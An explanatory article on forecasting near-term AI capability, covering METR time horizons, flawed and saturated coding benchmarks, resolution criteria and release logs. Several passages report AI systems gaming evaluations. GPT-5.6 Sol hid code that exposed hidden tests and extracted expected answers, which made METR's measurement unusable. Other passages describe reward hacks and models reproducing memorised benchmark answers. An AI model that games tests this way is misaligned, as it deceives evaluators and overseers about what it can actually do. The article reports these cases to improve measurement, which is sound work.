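# Forecasting near-term AI capability from recent releases and practitioner experience

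## What a near-term capability forecast is

A near-term AI capability forecast is a probability, or a range, for what AI systems will be able to do by a stated date three to eighteen months ahead. For example, a forecast might give a 60% chance that some publicly available model will pass nine in ten tasks of a named coding test by 30 June 2027. The claim "AI will soon write all our software" is an opinion rather than a forecast because it is too vague for any later event to settle. Most work in this area concerns software development because new models and coding tools appear every few weeks and researchers can measure coding better than almost any other kind of work.

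Eighteen months is a convention, but some arithmetic supports it. METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete. In January 2026 it reported that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Over three months, the slower rate multiplies today's length by 1.4 and the faster by 2.0, a difference that matters to few plans. Over eighteen months, the multipliers are about 7 and about 70. Further out, the forecast depends almost entirely on which rate is used.

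### From a prompt to a scored result

A model here is a program, trained on large amounts of text and code, that responds to text (the prompt) with more text. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a terminal. The harness is the software that gives the agent those tools, manages its memory and runs it through the task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

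Suppose a booking program returns the wrong date whenever a monthly reservation starts on the 31st. The prompt describes the fault and asks for a repair that leaves everything else unchanged. The harness passes the model this prompt and a list of tools. The model responds with a command, such as one to list the files. The harness runs the command on an isolated computer and adds the output to the model's input, and the model responds with its next command. After dozens of rounds, the agent has found the faulty function, changed it, run the program's own checks, and changed it again after a check failed. The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text processed. A scoring program then runs further checks that the prompt did not mention and records a pass if they all succeed.

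One run is weak evidence of what an agent can do, since the same agent may succeed today and fail tomorrow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure with six independent runs per task. If four of the six pass, the success rate on the booking task is 67%. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. If the agent in one of the four passing runs had found the hidden checks and copied out the expected answers, the rate would fall to 50%. METR also pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If three people completed the booking task in 60, 90 and 135 minutes, it would count as a 90-minute task.

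*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) used these human times to propose a measure called the time horizon, because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

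A horizon is almost meaningless without its success rate. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The horizon also depends on the harness. On identical tasks, OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of 94 minutes with METR's old testing software and 78 minutes with the new. A forecast about a model therefore applies to that model in a particular harness and at a particular success rate.

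### Scores, people and organisations

The forecast "AI will be twice as good at coding by next autumn" could refer to a test score, to what a person gets done with the tool, or to the output of a whole organisation. The usual measure of what a person gets done is uplift, or how many times more work they do with AI than without it. An organisation's output, such as the products it ships, also depends on reviewers, managers, hardware and customers, and none of these speeds up just because a model improves.

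These can differ widely within a single company. METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal polls estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's gain does not carry over to the company. Using the highest poll answer as a measure of Anthropic's output would have overstated it about sixfold.

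Even the twofold figure is a special case. It is based on a capability index, which gives each model a single score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Such an index can stand in for Anthropic's output only because Anthropic makes better models, so it would not work for a bank, for example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted largely by language models and checked by the human researchers, separates technical capability from deployment and from change in society at large. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement between forecasters to confusing the three. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please, May 2026) makes a similar point about business, that a record test result will not by itself persuade firms to hand over work.

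### How it differs from forecasting general AI

The better-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people, or superhuman AI. Changing only the definition can move these forecasts by decades. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

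Forecasts of superhuman AI also tend to depend on a theory of what happens once AI does AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the supposed feedback loop into links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable models. Any link could be weak. For example, more labour might achieve little if researchers lack the computing power for experiments, and Davidson thinks the speed-up observed so far does not rule this out for later stages. A forecast of next summer's best score on a coding test does not require most of this theory. It depends on developers continuing to release models, the test remaining usable, and the coming months resembling the recent past in some way the forecaster can state.

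The two kinds of forecast cannot be cleanly separated by how far ahead they look. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", a date within eighteen months of his remark. His claim depends on the strength of the feedback loop, while a forecast of a test score mostly does not. The test-score forecast still depends on it to some extent, because METR roughly estimates that the use of AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. A forecaster looking a year ahead therefore has to decide whether the pace will keep rising, which is a small part of the larger argument about the feedback loop.

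### Why the near term is hard

New models come out faster than people can assess them. Sarma and colleagues report that four frontier developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that each model briefly led on some benchmarks before the next overtook it. A year later, Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a weekly AI newsletter, returned from a holiday and wrote in *AI #196* that he had not yet assessed the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models or properly covered Google's Gemini Neon.

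Benchmarks can stop being useful in the meantime. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, and according to the RAND study this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years. METR's January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The shortage of long tasks became apparent with the next strong model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to establish whether progress had sped up. By May METR was warning that its suite gave unreliable values above 16 hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that this was true only at the 50% success rate and that the suite still had plenty of room at 80%. He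 was right that room remained, but a forecaster who switches to 80% is forecasting a different quantity. Changing the success rate also doesn't solve the problem raised in *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, which is that nobody can forecast future models' scores on tests hard enough to challenge them until those tests exist.

Results also arrive late. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, often longer, and METR skips some models. In August 2026, the newest entry on its public list was from May, and the list didn't include Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

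Outsiders also cannot see unreleased models. Anthropic estimated its acceleration at 1.7 times in the documentation of its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR arrived at 1.9 because it could include models still unreleased. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that on the public models alone one could argue for a single step up and an otherwise unchanged rate. Outsiders cannot check this for themselves, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This is a problem for a forecast of three or six months, because some of the models that will decide the question may already be running inside a company when the forecast is made.

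### Why coding has the best measurements

A computer can check code by running it and comparing the output with the expected one. Each check takes seconds and needs no human judge, so researchers can run thousands of them and build large coding benchmarks cheaply. Developers can use the same checks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that succeed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits this kind of training with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is hard to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

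The property that makes coding easy to measure also makes it quick to improve, so a coding trend is a poor sample of AI progress in general. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting levels, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results for public models on work relevant to AI research. The new suite included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The newer models were still graded "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

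Software work itself varies almost as much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 account of how its own researchers use agents, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring the training of a model, 35% for launching it, and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Programmers also do a good deal of work that no automatic check covers, such as finding out what a colleague meant.

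### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks under the same rules, so they are the best source for comparing models and identifying trends. They cannot measure how much of that performance carries over to ordinary work, where instructions are vague and the worker is expected to know the project.

Practitioners, who use AI tools in their own work, notice things that a scoring rule leaves out. GPT-6.2 Astra had high scores when OpenAI released it in November 2026, but Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found mostly negative feedback. Users reported that the model solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted. Reports like these appear within days of a release, but they come only from people who choose to write them, and they give poor estimates of quantities, as the polls at Anthropic showed.

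Records of real use are logs and counts of what agents did on actual assignments. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. No benchmark gets this close to real work. But the company decides what to publish and how to count a success, and people may hand over harder tasks as their tools improve, which would hide part of the progress. The records can also disagree with benchmarks. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are more than thirty times as long as OpenAI's internal ones.

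Expert judgement is the only one of the four that can address the future directly, and it can take account of things no dataset holds, such as a delayed data centre or a rumour about a training run. But its track record is thin. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field has too few settled forecasts to tell whose probabilities deserve trust, and that people in the same organisation with the same data reach very different conclusions. Well-placed experts can misjudge even the present. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

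### Who uses such forecasts

A company that budgets for coding tools is implicitly making a capability forecast, because better agents get more use. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September. Investors and the heads of AI laboratories make the same kind of forecast on a larger scale when they commit capital or plan research.

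Governments need to know how soon a rule or safeguard will have to deal with AI systems its drafters did not anticipate. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox describes METR's time-horizon chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. The RAND study advises officials to agree in advance on observable triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on their own. It also warns that a probability alone is of limited help to an official who wants to know whether a given measure would change that probability.

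Safety evaluators and developers work with the shortest deadlines. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced regular assessments of whether the industry poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems, with extrapolation as one input. Developers write capability thresholds into their safety policies and need time to prepare before a model crosses one, but that time can run out unnoticed. After reading the November 2026 report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that the company had apparently already passed the threshold its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

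## Writing a question that can still be settled

Most people want to know whether coding agents will be much better by next summer, but nobody can score an answer to that question. Forecasters therefore attach resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding how a question turned out. They write these rules before forecasting, because anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that supports their forecast.

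### Three answers to the vague version

Suppose someone asked the question in December 2025 and three people settled it the following November, each in good faith.

One of them, a benchmark reader, looks up SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks taken from real projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of frontier models on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so she answers yes.

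Her colleague trusts only METR. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three estimates of its time horizon, which were so far apart that METR endorsed none of them. So he declares the question impossible to settle.

A manager who cares about everyday work looks at company records. Naam calculates from these records that agents can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The manager answers no, but someone else could use the same OpenAI records to answer yes, because the agents' success rate on longer tasks more than doubled between March and October.

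All three read their evidence correctly. The question didn't specify which work counts, how large an improvement is "much better", or what the baseline is, so they had to decide for themselves.

### What the question has to fix

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats a benchmark score as an observation with seven labels: the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompts and harness, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. The score for the same model can change if any of the other six labels changes. The person who settles a forecasting question has to choose any labels the question doesn't specify.

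Writing the question starts with choosing a quantity, and some quantities are less sensitive to measurement error than others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%. A threshold of "four times last November's best" therefore depends much less on how METR timed people than a threshold of "40 hours" does, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratio.

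A question that uses a ratio should state the starting figure, because the same ratio can be harder to achieve from a higher starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The question should give one deadline for a model's release and a later one for its published result, because a model released on 28 June may have no published result until August.

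The source that settles the question should be a named page or publication. Its publisher may stop reporting or, like METR, skip some models, so the question should also name a fallback from a different organisation. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his audit sample came from METR's time-horizon programme, and a second METR page would probably fail along with the first.

The question should fix the spending limit as well as the harness, because extra attempts alone can raise a score. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing a task on each attempt, and the rules allow twenty attempts and count the best one, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Forecasters who run the test themselves can set a limit in dollars per task and allow one attempt, but those who rely on someone else's results can only say which of that evaluator's settings count.

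### When the test is discredited

SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of problems that people reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, together with the fixes that the projects adopted. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. It passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests, some of which the old code fails and some of which check that nothing else has broken. Many of the original problems were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each problem. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed this review as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models.

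Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so it was unclear whether the models or the test were at fault. The company took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one implementation. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. Another 5.1% had assorted other faults.

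The models' training data also contained some of the answers. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the description, for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning contained details from the software's release notes, including the parameter the hidden tests required.

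The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones models often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If those 82 were truly impossible, a model that hadn't memorized any answers could score at most about 84%. In tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter noted in August 2025 that the well-known scenario *AI 2027* required a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of that month, when the best was about 75%. The forecast missed, and flawed tests don't explain the miss, because 75% was well short of 84% too. But a model could hardly have reached 85% without having seen some of the answers.

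OpenAI advised developers to report SWE-bench Pro instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced the same switch for the center's public dashboard, which runs every model in the same setup. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of this test as well. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions, and this review counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Human engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation about five months after making it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

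Because of these faults, some tests failed correct work and others passed incomplete work, so adding a few points for unfair failures cannot correct a score. A pass rate of 80.3% means 587 tasks passed. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were not broken, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, at least 56 did.

A question tied to either test could still have been settled by a score, but the score would no longer have meant much. The criteria should therefore specify who can discredit a test. A sensible rule counts only the test's maintainer and the question's own source, because almost every benchmark has other critics and the losing side will always be able to quote one. If either withdraws the test before the deadline, the fallback settles the question. This is better than declaring the question void. Developers tend to audit a test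 once scores approach the top, so voiding removes cases of fast progress more often than cases of slow progress and distorts the forecaster's record.

### When the scoring rule decides the answer

In the earlier booking example, the success rate fell from 67% to 50% once the run with copied answers counted as a failure. Discarding that run instead would give three out of five, or 60%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the result by a factor of more than twenty.

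METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In some runs it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

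| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos on the lowest figure, but far ahead of both on the highest.

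Under the standard rule, Sol's result does not support a yes to the question "Will METR report a 50% horizon of more than 24 hours by 30 June 2026?", but under either of the other rules it settles the question as yes. A resolver could also refuse to use any of the figures, since METR considered none of them robust. One sentence in the criteria would have prevented the argument: "Cheating counts as failure, and a figure that METR declines to call robust does not count."

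Later corrections can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A model listed at 18 hours could have dropped to 14.4, below a threshold of 16. The criteria should specify whether to use the figure first published or the one shown at the deadline. They should also specify the version of the test, since GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its task suite in January 2026.

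### When the threshold is beyond the test

A test can confirm that a model has passed a threshold only if it contains tasks on both sides of that threshold. METR's suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not supply the number needed to settle a question about 40 hours. An estimate might well have appeared, but the interval of 13 to 11,400 hours in the table shows how little it could have settled. Tests scored in percentages have the same problem near the top of the scale, where most of the unsolved tasks are flawed.

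Before fixing a threshold, a forecaster can check whether the test would distinguish a model slightly below it from one slightly above. If it would not, the forecaster can lower the threshold or choose a harder test. The harder test is usually better when models already score close to the test's limit, because a lower threshold would make the answer nearly certain.

### Yes or no, how much, or when

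Yes/no questions suit a decision that depends on a threshold, such as a company's plan to move its maintenance work to agents if they pass a certain score. These questions are easy to settle and score, but a narrow miss counts the same as a total failure.

In a numeric question, the forecaster gives a range for a quantity, such as the best horizon on 30 June 2027 as a multiple of last November's. These questions suit budgets and research plans, where the size of the change matters. Several yes/no questions can provide much the same information. If a forecaster gives 85% to at least a doubling, 45% to at least a fourfold rise and 10% to at least an eightfold one, the implied probabilities are 15% for less than double, 40% for two to four times, 35% for four to eight and 10% for eight or more. A numeric question needs a rule for results beyond the range of the test, such as an open top category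 of "more than eight times".

Date questions ask when something will first happen. They suit people who have to finish preparing before it does, such as the developer of a safeguard. The possible answers must include "not within the period". Publication delays affect date questions the most, because any delay in evaluating a model makes the answer later, whereas a delay can change the answer to a yes/no question only if the event happens near the deadline.

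### The question rewritten

The version below is for someone writing in early December 2026. It starts from Kinniment and colleagues' update of METR's time-horizon chart.

> Will a model released to the public by 30 June 2027 have a 50% time horizon at least four times as long as that of the best public model in METR's update of 20 November 2026? Before anyone makes a forecast, the question's author copies that best figure here in hours and checks that METR's tasks can measure a horizon four times as long. "Public" means that any paying customer can use the model without individual approval. METR must publish the new figure by 30 September 2027, using the same edition of its tasks. METR may use any harness for its main estimate, but its usual limit on text processed per run applies, and a result does not count if METR raised that limit for one model alone. Runs with cheating count as failures.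 A figure that METR calls unreliable or not robust does not count. If METR corrects either figure, the version on its site on 30 September 2027 is used. The answer is yes if any model meets these terms. It is no if none does and METR has a valid figure for the public model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index on 30 June 2027. In every other case, including METR's withdrawal of the test, the answer is yes only if the index's best score for a public model on 30 June 2027 is at least 10 points above that of 30 November 2026, in the same edition. If the index has closed too, the question is void.

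The factor of four leaves the answer uncertain. Newsroom America reports that horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that pace, horizons would grow about 3.4 times in the seven months from the end of November to the end of June, so a modest change of pace could determine the answer.

The fallback uses a capability index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Naam describes a rule of thumb in which about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a fourfold rise, or two doublings, corresponds to about 10 points. The match is rough, partly because the main question uses the 50% horizon, though METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends. Without the clause about the leading model, a missing measurement would count as evidence of slow progress.

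The benchmark reader, her colleague and the manager would agree on whether the answer was yes, though they might still disagree about whether a yes here means that agents are "much better".

A short checklist covers the points that most often go wrong:

- Does the question give the quantity, the starting figure and the threshold as numbers?
- Could the test distinguish a model just above the threshold from one just below it?
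- Are there separate deadlines for the release and for the published result?
- Do the criteria name the source, the edition of the test, the harness and the spending limit?
- How do cheating, several competing figures and later corrections count?
- Who can declare the test discredited, and which independent source decides then?
- Would two people who disagree about AI reach the same answer from these rules alone?

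## Keeping a record of model and tool releases

Whoever settles the question about June 2027 will need to know when each model went on sale, which harness and edition of the test produced its score, and what that score was at the time. These facts are easy to record in the week of a release but hard to recover later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after launching GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A forecaster therefore needs a release log, a dated table in which old rows stay unchanged and every correction gets a new row.

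### What to write down

Each row should give the date, what changed, the reasoning-effort setting, the price per task, who ran the test, the benchmark version, and who can use the model. Most of these are harder to record correctly than they seem.

A release can have several dates, because developers often announce a model, give it to selected customers and open it to everyone on different days. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, publishes *Results*, a dated list of the models it has tested. The list puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10 November 2026, a day after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes Fable 5.2 as arriving soon after Carbon. Both could be right if they refer to different events, so the log should label each date with the event it marks.

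A product name can also cover more than one model. The list has two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the October version scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 72.9% for the September version. The log should therefore include the full version name. A change to a harness should have its own row, even when the model stays the same.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much text a model works through before it answers. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) compares drawings of a pelican on a bicycle by the new Astra and its predecessor at several effort settings. The new model's list prices were 20% lower. Its drawing cost 18 cents at the xhigh setting, against 34 cents for the older model, but 89 cents at max, against 63. One drawing can't establish typical costs, but it is enough to show that list prices are no substitute for measuring the cost per task.

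Each entry should state who can use the model and how they get access. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is available on every paid plan, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's record of 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, is for Mythos. That score would not count for a question that excludes models requiring individual approval, as the June 2027 question does.

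### An entry for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as the model for customers' hardest projects. In the entry below, the company's claims come from IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and the outside results come from those Zvi collected.

| Column | Entry |
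|---|---|
| Date | 17 November 2026, general release |
| Change | New model, `gpt-6.2-astra`, successor to GPT-6 Astra |
| Access | Public, through ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API (the interface for programmers) |
| List price | $8 per million tokens (units of text) of input, $40 per million of output |
| OpenAI's claim: Agents' Last Exam | 5.5 points above Fable 5.2, at about 5% of its cost per task; Astra at xhigh, Fable at max |
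| OpenAI's claim: GDPval v2, an internal test | 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, with 22% fewer output tokens |
| ARC Prize: ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 70.3%, $24,200 for the whole test |
| ARC Prize: ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 100.0% at max, $4,100 for the whole test |
| Artificial Analysis: Intelligence Index | 62, level with Fable 5.2 at xhigh and behind Fable 5.2 at max |
| Epoch AI: Capabilities Index | Level with Fable 5.2 |

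On OpenAI's claims alone, Astra is clearly ahead of Fable 5.2, but neither outside index supports that. Test conditions may explain part of the difference. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that used a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, the other nine could have moved its score by up to 3.7 points in either direction, which is most of Astra's 5.5-point lead.

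Outside testers also disagree with one another. Zvi reviewed the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety and capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra at the frontier for cyber capabilities, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. Averaging the two findings would hide the disagreement, so the log should record both.

### Why the harness needs its own column

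On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by experiment. People can solve all of the games.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the two scores to different harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model retains only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's interface to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

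| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two published scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. With effort set to max in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points, and at medium it is 60. Constantin notes that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, so the harness mattered far more than the effort. Higher effort also made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer moves, whereas it made Willison's drawing more expensive.

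Without a harness column, the log would show a misleading jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI had since obtained 38.3% from Sol by preserving its reasoning and condensing old context, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The rise from Sol to Astra was 55 points in the Standard harness and roughly 62 with these two features. Both rises are very large, but the mixed comparison gives 92 points. Readers of ARC Prize's own list could easily make the same mistake, because it has one ARC-AGI-3 figure per release and no column for the harness.

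ARC Prize's co-founder, François Chollet, rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings available to every API customer, as long as the settings and the cost are public. He admits that using different settings for different developers makes the comparison less equal. The Standard harness is better for comparing models, and the adapter is closer to what a customer can get done, so it is useful to record both. By November the adapter score had almost no room to rise, but GPT-6.2 Astra improved the Standard score from 62.7% to 70.3% and cut the cost of the adapter run at max by about three quarters.

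### Selected tests and new editions

Developers choose which tests appear in a launch announcement. OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 compared it with other companies' models on nine benchmarks, which Zvi thought OpenAI had selected to emphasise its price advantage. Selection alone can create an apparent lead. Suppose a developer runs its model and an equally good rival on twenty tests, and each model has an even chance of winning each test. The developer's model has a 75% chance of winning at least nine, and the developer could then publish charts for nine of those wins and leave out the other tests.

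The log should also note missing results. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) observes that OpenAI published no result for the model on GDPval, the company's test of professional work. OpenAI left this out even though it defines AGI in terms of economic work. An outsider can't tell why a company left out a result, but a list of the tests reported at each launch makes it easy to see which ones have disappeared.

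Independent indices avoid this selection, but their scores are comparable only within one edition. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish broadcaster's report, follows the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index through three editions in about a week of September 2026:

| Edition | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

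The models were the same throughout. Edition 4.2 dropped a saturated science test and added new ones, and 4.3 added tests of terminal use and business automation, where Astra did better than Fable. Artificial Analysis (2026) also corrected errors in its answer keys and kept more of the test material secret, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. These were reasonable improvements, but comparing Astra's 53 from one edition with Fable's 66 from another gives a 13-point gap, when the gap within any single edition was never more than five.

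Converting old scores into new ones takes more than adding a constant. Costa compared seven models that METR had tested on both its old and its new task suite. On average, a doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old suite would become about 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models. This correction is uncertain because, with only seven models, the data are compatible with anything from almost no stretching of the scale to nearly twice as much as estimated. It is safer to start a new series with each edition of the suite and use the models tested on both as a rough link.

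### How often to check

Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader on its Capabilities Index from February 2024 to June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 had led for about a year before this period. OpenAI's o1 has held the longest lead since then, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

If leads ended at random and lasted a median of seven weeks, the chance of the leader changing would be about 9% in any one week, 33% in four weeks and 72% in a quarter. A quarterly check would usually find a new leader, but could miss one that had gained and lost the lead since the last check. Monthly checks are enough for most forecasts with a year to run, but weekly checks make sense in the last two months, when a single release can decide the answer.

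The lead can change hands on a very small gain, though. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. By the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, one point lengthens that horizon by about 15%. The log should therefore record the size of each change, and the forecaster should respond to that size rather than to the change of leader.

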